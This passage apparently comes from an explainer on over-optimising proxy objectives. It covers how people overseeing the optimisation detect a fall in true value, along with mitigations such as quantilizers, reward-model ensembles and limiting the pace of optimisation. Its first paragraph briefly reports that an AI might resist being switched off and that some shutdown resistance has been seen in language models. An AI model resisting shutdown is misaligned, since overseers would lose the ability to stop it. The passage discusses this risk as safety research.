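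People overseeing the optimisation also have to identify why true value is changing. It may fall because of a natural disaster or an opponent's actions while the optimisation is still doing good. It may also rise for unrelated reasons and hide the damage. Even after people recognise the problem, laws or institutions may oblige them to continue, and an AI might resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of such resistance in language models, though he says it is unclear how much of it is role-play. He thinks making an AI accept a shutdown is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state.

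The interactive scheme needs an even earlier warning, because the designer has to change the proxy before the trade-offs become harmful. Learning what people want while the system is in use also depends on timely feedback, at least for irreversible actions.

Quantilizers, penalties for leaving trusted behaviour and the angle-based stopping rule don't require anyone to notice a decline. Nor do ensembles of reward models or agents that leave the omitted components alone. But designers have to get other things right in advance, such as the base distribution, the correlation between proxy and true value, or which parts of the world to protect. The methods won't reveal mistakes in these, so designers still have reason to watch for a decline.

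Limiting optimisation also makes a late warning more useful. If the platform's proxy score rises by half a point a week instead of a whole point, managers with a four-week delay will stop at a score of 12 instead of 14. True value will then be 19.5 instead of 16.
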